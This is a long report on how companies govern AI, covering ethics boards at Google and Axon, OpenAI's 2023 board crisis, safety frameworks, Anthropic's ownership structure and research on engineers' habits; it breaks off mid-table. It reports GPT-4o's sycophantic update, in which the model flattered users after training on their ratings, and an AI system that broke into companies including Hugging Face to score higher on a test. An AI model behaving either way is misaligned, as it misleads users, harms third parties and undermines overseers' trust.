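A less obvious reason was to speed up decisions. One consultant said that companies without a way to settle ethical questions often did nothing, because the cautious people always won the argument. These companies might use only 30% or 40% of their data. A clear process let companies approve more projects as well as reject some. Interviewees also mentioned competitive advantage and, in some cases, the company's own values.

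Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that data ethics managers have an interest in believing their work is good for business. In their survey, more than 75% of companies in industries that had faced critical media coverage had a policy on these risks, compared with 40% in other industries. This offers some support for the importance of reputation, although the difference was not statistically significant in such a small sample. If reputation is the main motive, governance is likely to be weakest where outsiders cannot see what a company is doing.

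### What a company can do that a regulator cannot

A company can examine a product before anyone outside has seen it. When Microsoft was developing its image generator MAI-Image-1, the team first tested the model without safety filters, then added them and tested it again. They noticed that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children. The team made the filters stricter, accepting that they would also block some harmless images. A regulator would be unlikely to find such a detail in a model's documentation, and lawmakers could hardly anticipate it.

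Companies can also act quickly. In 2025 Microsoft set up a programme to give teams early guidance on new capabilities, such as assistants that remember past conversations or operate a computer, before it had formal policies for them. A company can strengthen or weaken its own rules in a few weeks if its executives agree.

People inside a company know things that are hard to learn from outside, such as which dataset a team chose because it was cheap or which test it skipped to meet a deadline. Hub-and-spoke arrangements are meant to use this knowledge by placing reviewers close to the engineers, but they work only if engineers are willing to tell the reviewers what they know.

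Internal rules can also apply in every country where a company operates. A multinational employer could require the same bias test for applicants in New York, Warsaw and Nairobi, whatever the local law. It could also run the test only in New York, where the law requires it.

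## Does company governance hold when ethics costs money?

A company can usually drop an internal rule as easily as it adopted it, so corporate governance is tested hardest when a rule would block a product, a sale or a lead over competitors. Several companies have faced that test in public since 2019. They are not a fair sample, because resignations and dismissals make the news, while outsiders seldom hear about a review board that talks a team out of a bad idea. But the people involved have described, in one case under oath, who had authority and what they knew.

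### Advisers who could not say no

Google announced an external advisory council on AI on 26 March 2019 and abolished it on 4 April, before its first meeting. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) listed eight members and four meetings planned for that year, on subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council had no power to overrule Google.

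Within a week, one member of Google's AI ethics council had declined the invitation to join, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. Thousands of employees signed a letter demanding the removal of another member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism* reports that they objected to what they described as her hostility to transgender people, LGBTQ people and immigrants. Google decided that the council could not work as intended and ended it.

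In *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) recalls that the council's members were going to spend a whole day, as their first task, looking for weaknesses in a facial recognition policy that Google had drafted. The review never happened, so nobody knows whether Google would have taken their advice. The episode is better evidence of how insecure such a body is, since managers had created it and could abolish it in a three-sentence note, and employees with no formal role had more influence over its future than its members did.

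Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board that lasted longer and achieved more. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the board helped keep facial recognition out of Axon's products and led the company to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media. The board then spent more than a year considering drones armed with Tasers. Axon proposed a narrow pilot in which police would use a drone only where they might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against it but, knowing Axon might go ahead anyway, also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need.

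On 2 June 2022, nine days after a gunman attacked an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a plan to station Taser-armed drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras streaming in real time. Its ethics board had never considered this use. The chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had begged the chief executive, Rick Smith, to consult the board first, as the board's operating principles required. Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June, and Axon paused the project the same day.

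MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that Smith went ahead because he thought the drones might save lives and that the public should discuss the idea. Axon later estimated that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal police shootings it had examined. It did not explain the analysis when The Markup asked, so outsiders could not check the figure.

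Axon remained interested in armed robots after the pause. In April 2023 the company again described them as a distant opportunity, and in July it bought a drone manufacturer. It replaced the board with a council, led by an Axon executive, that reviews a limited number of products a year. The board's earlier success has also weakened. Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* carries an Associated Press report that Axon has tested body cameras with facial recognition in Edmonton. Smith says the test is not a product launch, while Friedman worries that the company is moving ahead without enough public debate or expert vetting.

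For several years, Axon followed advice that probably cost it some sales. But the board could not enforce its right to be consulted, and when Axon ignored that right, members' only remedy was to resign publicly. Ryan Calo, a law professor who was one of the nine who resigned, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop".

### A board that could dismiss the chief executive

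OpenAI's directors had much more authority than Axon's advisers. OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit in 2015, and the nonprofit's board controlled the business that produced ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for being "not consistently candid" (Robison, 2023, *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*).

OpenAI's board could not sustain its decision to remove Altman. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated Altman and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor, and South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that other investors were also trying to bring Altman back. Altman returned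 within days, and three of the directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, lost their seats.

The former directors say their main problem was getting reliable information. In 2026, McCauley testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe what Altman told them. Toner has accused Altman of lying to other directors to force her out after she co-wrote a paper that presented the safety approach of a competitor, Anthropic, more favourably than OpenAI's. OpenAI gave Fortune (2024) no comment on that account.

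A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In the summary OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or letting Altman respond, and that they had not expected to destabilise the company.

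This makes the crisis a better example of the limits of legal power than of directors choosing safety over profit, which is how people often tell it. The board had the right to dismiss Altman, but OpenAI would have been worth little without its staff, who had somewhere else to work. A board with documented evidence and a successor whom employees trusted might have done better. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late, so his lawsuit did not settle whether OpenAI had neglected its mission.

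### Conditions imposed from outside

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have made its business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a public mission alongside profit. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the plan, a separate nonprofit would have done charitable work with no stated connection to AI safety.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California objected. State attorneys general supervise charities, and Delaware's represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". OpenAI changed its plan in 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control. In October, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) listed the commitments OpenAI had made to avoid a legal challenge:

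- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings, and receives the information that the directors get.
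- OpenAI must warn the attorney general of significant changes to its governance.

These terms address several weaknesses that the 2023 crisis exposed. The committee's chair no longer depends on the chief executive's goodwill for information, and anyone who wants to weaken the committee has to deal with a public official. But the terms required little separation between the nonprofit's board and the company's. The nonprofit had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors did not also serve on the company's board, and the committee's chair counted as one of them. The others could serve on both, so the same people may largely be overseeing themselves. Weissman, a critic, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

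### The update that testers thought was slightly off

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people were then using in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

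OpenAI trains a model by rewarding some answers more than others. For this update it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a model that learns from their ratings can learn to agree too much. OpenAI believes that the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

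Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company chose to rely on the positive results from the tests and the user trial over the expert testers' impressions.

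OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it saw that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement.

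The account comes from OpenAI itself and omits who made the decision and how many testers had doubts, but it shows a weakness that a review board might not have fixed. People with relevant knowledge raised concerns before the release, but the process gave more weight to numerical evidence, which measured what users liked. Reversing the decision also cost OpenAI fairly little, since it had an older version ready. A company that had built a year's business plan around a product might not have withdrawn it in four days.

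### Safety frameworks for the most capable models

OpenAI's checks for GPT-4o could block a launch mainly because of the risk that malicious users would cause direct harm with the model. OpenAI also tests its most capable models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build biological weapons, under the rules in its frontier safety framework.

A framework of this kind is a set of conditional promises. The company sets a threshold, which is a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving someone with little training serious help in making a biological weapon. It then tests new models for that capability. If a model has it, or the company cannot rule it out, the company must add certain safeguards before release. These may include filters on dangerous answers and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Still more dangerous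 capabilities may require safeguards during development.

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The promises have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the policy's threshold for weapons. The safeguards cost money and probably blocked some harmless requests, but they did not stop the release.

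Companies decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. Executives then decide, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Outside evaluators sometimes test a model too, but the company normally chooses them and controls what they see.

Companies can also rewrite their safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability under the framework and left it to other policies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its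 original commitment to stop training more capable models if its safety measures had not kept up. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits it to publishing regular risk reports.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. That may be right, but the objection was already reasonable in 2023, when the company made the promise. Google also dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Some revisions do improve a framework, since early thresholds were vague and companies have learned more about testing. But outsiders find it hard to tell an improvement from a retreat, because companies describe both as improvements. This now matters more in California, because state law requires large developers to follow whatever framework they publish.

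The frameworks also cover only part of what people mean by AI ethics. Thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, for example, reveal little about how OpenAI handles discrimination. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) searched 424 articles that OpenAI had published on its website up to July 2025. Only 16 contained the word "ethics" or a variant of it, most of them just once. The articles from 2024 alone contained words such as "safe" and "safety" 687 times. Word counts cannot show what a company does, and a model tested for safety may also be fair.

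### How well companies keep voluntary promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting what models can and cannot do. Sixteen companies eventually signed. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

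A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe to potential thieves. But the lack of public evidence is itself a serious problem for a voluntary promise. No one can enforce the promise, so the main penalty for breaking it is embarrassment, which requires outsiders to know that the company broke it.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade companies on their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, got a D or D−. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The grades partly reflect the institute's own view of what companies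 should do, and they don't cover events in 2026. The differences between companies are probably more informative than the grades themselves, since all of the companies faced similar commercial pressure.

### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to structure its ownership to resist commercial pressure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can give weight to safety without shareholders successfully suing them for neglecting profit. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The trust's power was meant to grow in stages, from choosing one of five directors to choosing three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

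Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the structure in its filing:

| Who holds the shares | Power | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The public and other holders of ordinary shares | At most 49.9% of the vote | Generally cannot change the result of any vote |
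| The seven founders, through one special share | 50.1% of the vote, enough to elect the directors whom the trust does not choose | Follows the public's vote if most founders cannot agree; ends if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days |
| The trust, through one special share | Elects a majority of the board | No right to profits; no expiry date |

Investors who dislike an expensive safety measure therefore cannot vote out the people responsible. They also cannot do anything if the founders decide to take more risk. Then the main internal check is the trust, which can elect four of the seven directors.

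The trust does not fully control one of the four seats that make up its majority, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on one in TechCrunch. If the trust wants to fill that seat, or to remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. In a serious dispute, the trust might therefore control only three of the seven seats by itself. OpenAI's directors lost in 2023 because the staff sided with the chief executive, and Anthropic has given its staff a formal role in a similar dispute. This could protect the company from reckless trustees, but it also gives the side with more popular leaders a way to win.

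Other parts of the arrangement are hard to judge from outside. Before the listing, loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust agreement was not public, and guessed that it let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. One of the trust's four board seats was vacant, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie among the directors. The trustees choose their own successors, which protects them from dismissal by the company but also means they answer to few people.

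### What Anthropic disclosed, and what it delayed

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because models that help build their successors could improve faster than people can test them. The company reaches the threshold if it observes or expects such a speed-up.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this question using Anthropic's internal data. On 5 November 2026 it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, in an amended S-1, the filing American companies make before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what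 it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

The sequence shows how outside checks can work, although the timing does not prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind. An evaluator with access to internal data corrected the company's report, and the company then made a statement in a document that can make it liable to investors if it misleads them. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers to speed up. That reason is plausible, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

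On 30 November, Amodei announced in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment", meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to projects that included alignment.

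No law required Anthropic to accept this delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The benefit looks much smaller. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, probably in part because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continued. The estimate relies on many uncertain assumptions and does not measure what Anthropic might gain from better security. Still, it suggests that a company can make a large sacrifice without changing the industry's pace very much.

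### The cost of acting alone

Companies say none of them can solve this problem alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, even though both would be better off if they cooperated. If every leading developer slowed down, each would keep its place and have more time for safety, but a developer that slowed down alone would lose customers, staff and investment, and the others might reach dangerous capabilities at nearly the same time. A Fudan University summary of one proposal for a pause makes the same point and adds that a pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with some way of checking that they had.

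The argument is strong against stopping for a year but weaker against cheaper measures, because a company does not need its competitors' agreement to consult its ethics board before an announcement or to listen to its testers. The argument also suits companies that do not want to slow down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, said that an earlier call by Anthropic for a coordinated slowdown was not genuine and that Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead". The six-week delay is some evidence against that view but does not settle it.

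Developers have also stopped on their own after an alarming incident. In July 2026 Altman said that a security breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. According to Axios, the breach happened when an AI system broke into companies including Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed temporary slowdowns at Anthropic that September but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Verifiable pacing matters to competitors as well as the public, because a company risks less by slowing down if it can verify that others have done the same.

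### What made some checks stronger than others

None of the internal bodies in these cases clearly forced a company to give up something valuable for long. Axon's ethics board came closest, as Axon followed its advice on facial recognition for several years. The biggest change came from outside, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California made OpenAI abandon an announced restructuring plan that it had strong financial reasons to want.

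The attorneys general of Delaware and California had advantages that a company's own advisers lacked. They could go to court, which gave OpenAI a reason to negotiate, and OpenAI could not dismiss them. Delaware's office spent a year on its review and hired its own lawyers and financial advisers, so it did not have to rely on OpenAI's explanations. It also published the conditions, so journalists and campaigners can notice if OpenAI breaks them.

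| Body | Formal power | Access to information | Who could remove or weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council, 2019 | Advice only | Never met | Google's managers |
| Axon's ethics board, 2022 | Advice only | Good on the pilot, none on the school plan | Axon's managers |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Could dismiss the chief executive | Depended on the chief executive | Staff and investors, in practice |
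| OpenAI's safety committee, since 2025 | Can halt a release | Chair attends company board meetings | The nonprofit's board, under the attorneys general's scrutiny |
| Anthropic's trust, 2026 | Elects a board majority, with a check on one seat | Unclear from public documents | Possibly a large majority of shareholders |

Legal power is the easiest of these advantages to put into a company's constitution, but OpenAI's first board had it and still lost. Information may be harder to secure. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses one of Amodei's legislative proposals, which would place outside evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees. They would see more than a director who reads a few reports each quarter, but they would still need someone to act on what they found.

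Publicity works faster than the other checks, but its effect fades sooner. Nine resignations stopped Axon's drone project in a day, after an 8–4 vote against it had failed to, but within a year the company was exploring the idea again. Publicity can also work against a check, as it did when Google's staff opposed the council and OpenAI's staff opposed the board. In both cases employees had the power to decide the outcome, though neither company's formal structure had given it to them.

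## What do engineers do in practice, and what changes their habits?

Boards and review committees see only a small share of the decisions that shape an AI system. Engineers make most of the others during ordinary work, when they choose data, decide which tests to run, or judge whether to spend another day investigating an odd result. They seldom look up a policy first and mostly do what their team usually does.

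### How a team's culture steers its work

What a company measures and rewards probably influences engineers' habits most. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Product teams there pursued "North Star" metrics, the few numbers a company treats as its main signs of success, such as revenue or monthly users. One interviewee, given the pseudonym Dave, said that quarterly goals get in the way however much people want to do a good job. The burden of proof also fell on people who wanted more caution, since nobody had to show that a product was harmless. James, an intern, had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by letting a harmful feature run freely than by slowing it down, and he never saw strong enough evidence.

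Measurement also affects which worries count as evidence. When OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update, good test results outweighed some testers' sense that the model was slightly off. Widder (2024) argues in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* that even ethics practices can have this effect. Model cards, short documents about how a model performs, give numbers more authority and can push aside people's own experience. Some of Ali and colleagues' interviewees were trying to define a metric for ethics because their employers rewarded metrics. But when one recommended fairness software, engineers asked whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%, and such questions often had no clear answer.

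Defaults in a team's tools matter because engineers are busy. If the software runs a bias test whenever someone changes a hiring model, skipping the test takes effort. Engineers on a tight deadline may skip a test that they have to remember to run in a separate program.

In many software teams, a second engineer reads each change before it joins the shared code. This code review is a good time to ask ethical questions, such as why a model uses applicants' postcodes. But reviewers look for what the team has taught them to look for, often bugs and slow or unreadable code. The most important choice may also be hard to spot, since a decision to train a hiring tool on ten years of managers' choices can appear in the code as one line naming a data file.

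A reviewer who notices a problem has to feel able to say so. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers about their ethical concerns at work. Trust and easy access to executives made it easier to speak up, while hostile managers, or senior people who called ethics discussions a waste of time, made it harder. But some engineers found it harder to raise a concern with a boss they liked, and one said that working remotely helped because the manager's opinion mattered less.

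Teams also learn from how their managers talk about failure. One engineer in that study raised a possible fault in safety simulations for construction cranes. Everyone was already anxious about the simulations because several cranes had recently been in high-profile accidents, and the company investigated and found a data entry error. By contrast, Siva, a director whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, said he had never noticed a fairness issue around a launch and that such issues rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. If a manager believes that well-run teams don't have these problems, an engineer who finds one has a reason to keep quiet.

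### What 161 studies found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) brings together much of the research on these habits. It covers 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who do responsible AI work in companies, on matters such as fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. The earliest paper dates from 2019, and the search ended in August 2025. They read all the papers without using generative AI.

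Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies, with 27 participants on average. Surveys were used in 28 studies and workshops in 26, and some studies combined methods. Only three observed and questioned people as they worked, and only two ran controlled experiments. The research is therefore much stronger evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of whether a practice changes the product.

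According to Deng and colleagues, practice improved after 2022. In earlier studies, researchers often met developers who had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they reported a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. The table shows how the studies' descriptions of daily work changed.

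| Activity | Studies up to 2022 | Studies since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness testing | Often absent, or the work of one motivated person | Regular procedures in many teams, sometimes starting when they define the problem |
| Explaining models | Improvised methods with little guidance | More formal goals, requirements and internal audits |
| Documentation | Missing or patchy, with little reward for doing it | More standard, and part of some people's performance targets |
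| Roles | Individual advocates | More dedicated engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts |
| Fairness software | Unfamiliar to many practitioners | In regular use, often with local changes |

The clearest change is in fairness testing. In the early studies, some developers came across bias by accident or began checking for it after an informal chat. Some companies told staff to respond to public scandals, and ideally avoid them, but not to search for harmful bias. By 2025, researchers were describing teams with their own testing pipelines and some developers who ran the tests out of habit.

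The priority companies give this work changed much less. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that it ranks below building and releasing products. Responsible AI teams are understaffed, and engineers who could test for fairness often have to work on the main model instead. Startups struggle most because they are trying to survive and usually have no specialists.

More than 100 papers found the available guidance too abstract or poorly matched to a team's product. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, companies struggled to apply large technology firms' published guidelines because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development. Most tools examine a model's output and offer less help with earlier steps, such as deciding what the model should predict or how to label the data.

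Over 120 papers also report a lack of knowledge or training, which can make a good tool misleading. In one study, participants mistakenly tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data. In another, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. Wider use of fairness software is therefore weak evidence that systems have become fairer.

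These totals count papers rather than companies, and researchers who ask about obstacles will usually hear about some, so the totals cannot show what share of teams neglects this work. The improvement may also partly reflect whom researchers could interview. Once companies had created responsible AI jobs, researchers could recruit the people in those jobs, who know their employer's procedures best. Other employees may know very little. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers at large technology firms through their own networks, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

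The reviewed studies sampled mostly Western participants, and only nine included people from Asia. Most examined older kinds of machine learning, and there was little on generative AI. Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sells AI and promotes its own responsible AI programme. All nine have also written studies of the kind they reviewed, which gives them expertise and some interest in seeing the field progress. However, their findings about priorities and resources are unflattering to the industry.

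### The personal cost of raising ethical issues

Most of the ethics advocates Ali and colleagues interviewed found their coworkers agreeable. Difficulties arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Few advocates could require a change, so they had to persuade product managers, who controlled the time and money. One advocate, Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Another, Ayesha, needed engineers' help but had to avoid asking for it too often.

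Many teams consulted the ethics advocates only after training the model, when changes were most expensive. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the advocates needed to persuade people. One intern, James, had three bosses in three months.

Promotions tended to depend on launches and metrics, so ethics advocates who delayed a product could damage careers, including their own. Sam, who had left a large technology company for a non-profit, said calling loudly for more caution was risky because the process had no place for it. Dave had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer but left because he expected to have to act as a whistle-blower, without protection, if a problem appeared near a launch. Interviewees thought people from marginalised backgrounds often faced more of this pressure. Some felt a duty to speak up because they had experienced discrimination.

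These accounts come from a small and unusual group. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements, legal advice or privacy concerns. Four participants did not want to be recorded. Those who declined may have had worse experiences or less to say, but their reasons suggest that even talking about this work can feel risky.

A few interviewees described a different arrangement, in which every product started with an impact assessment and a committee reviewed sensitive uses. They mostly liked it. A required review makes raising problems part of someone's job, so advocates no longer have to risk losing colleagues' goodwill each time they object.

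Malone-Gawu's doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025, released in 2026) reports moral fatigue among AI practitioners, a weariness that comes from repeated ethical strain. Interviewees had to justify fairness work against deadlines, budgets and performance metrics, and their intentions to design responsibly weakened over time. The study's nine interviews cannot show how common the problem is, but Deng and colleagues also found many reports of burnout, which practitioners linked to understaffing and to work outside their formal roles.

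### What worries engineers, and what they can do about it

Research on responsible AI usually asks how engineers apply principles such as fairness. In mid-2022, Widder and colleagues instead asked 115 people whether they had ever had ethical concerns about software they were asked to work on, and then interviewed 21 of them. Military uses came up most often (17 people), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Some concerns were about whether a product should exist, which a fairness test cannot settle.

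How much an engineer could do depended largely on whether the concern was about a bug, a feature or the whole business. Companies often welcome reports of a bug, as with the crane simulations, because they want their products to work. Features are harder to challenge. One engineer, working on software that checked whether properties qualified for insurance, had to round down their coordinates, which could have wrongly denied people cover. The engineer suggested adding a third answer, "maybe", for properties near a boundary. The client refused, a manager threatened to fire the engineer, and the engineer quit. Another engineer, who worked for a payday lender, saw no point in objecting because the only remedy would have been to close the business.

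Some engineers succeeded with arguments that had little to do with ethics. A researcher worried about software that identifies people from their faces persuaded managers to build a tool that only checks whether two pictures show the same person, by arguing that the team had too few people for the harder project. This benefited the people whom the software might have identified, but the company had not accepted the ethical objection and could return to the original plan once it had more staff.

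Engineers also found it easier to object if they had savings or supportive parents, and harder if they had dependants or medical conditions. One interviewee pointed out that Indian engineers on H-1B work visas may have to leave the United States if they lose their job and can't quickly find another. Members of the same team can therefore face very different risks when they raise the same concern, whatever the company's policy on speaking up.

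Widder and colleagues looked for people with concerns, so their study cannot show how many engineers have them. A 2024 survey gives a rough idea. More than half of 421 developers said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), which describes research from the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Regret may come only after a release, so the survey does not show how many saw the problem in time.

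Engineers also seem to notice some principles more readily than others. Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at Australia's national science agency about the government's eight AI principles. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews and privacy in 17, but fairness in only 10 and human-centred values in 3. The interviewers asked people to concentrate on the three or four principles most relevant to their work, and someone who models crops may seldom face questions of discrimination. But reliability also has an advantage because engineers already treat it as part of doing the job well. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, surveyed 414 people in AI roles in 43 countries and found that their familiarity with AI ethics principles varied.

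A strong developer culture may not reflect what the public wants. Selling and Strimling (2026), in *Shaping AI from within*, conclude that AI developers' values and ideological views differ significantly from those of the wider population. In one study reviewed by Deng and colleagues, a representative sample of Americans gave transparency, accountability and privacy higher priority than practitioners did. Giving engineers more power over ethical choices could therefore produce more careful products that still neglect some of the public's concerns.

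### Persuading the unconvinced

Most tools for responsible AI (RAI) assume that the user wants to find problems. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied people who did not. In 2023 they observed 15 meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation and interviewed five of its staff. The organisation's governance team supplied templates, training and personal coaching.

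Its data scientists largely ignored all this. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation in a design template. One team filled in its assessments after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about a project's risks, another data scientist immediately said there were none. Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage had taught people to associate fairness with race and gender, so projects that involved neither seemed safe.

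The researchers responded with "sticky stories", invented accounts of severe and surprising harm that a participant's own system might cause. In one example, software for planning repairs learns that hardly anyone uses a building's accessibility lift, so it gives the lift low priority. The lift breaks down and traps the disabled employee who relies on it. A language model generates the stories by combining types of harm with people who could suffer them, including people a team might overlook. It then makes the stories more surprising and concrete and selects the two most severe.

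Twenty-nine practitioners took part in the test, most of them not already advocates of responsible AI. Each looked for possible harms in one of their own projects, first without stories and then with two stories and a different fairness goal. The researchers randomly assigned people either sticky stories or ordinary ones of similar length that a language model had written from a simple prompt.

| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
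|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
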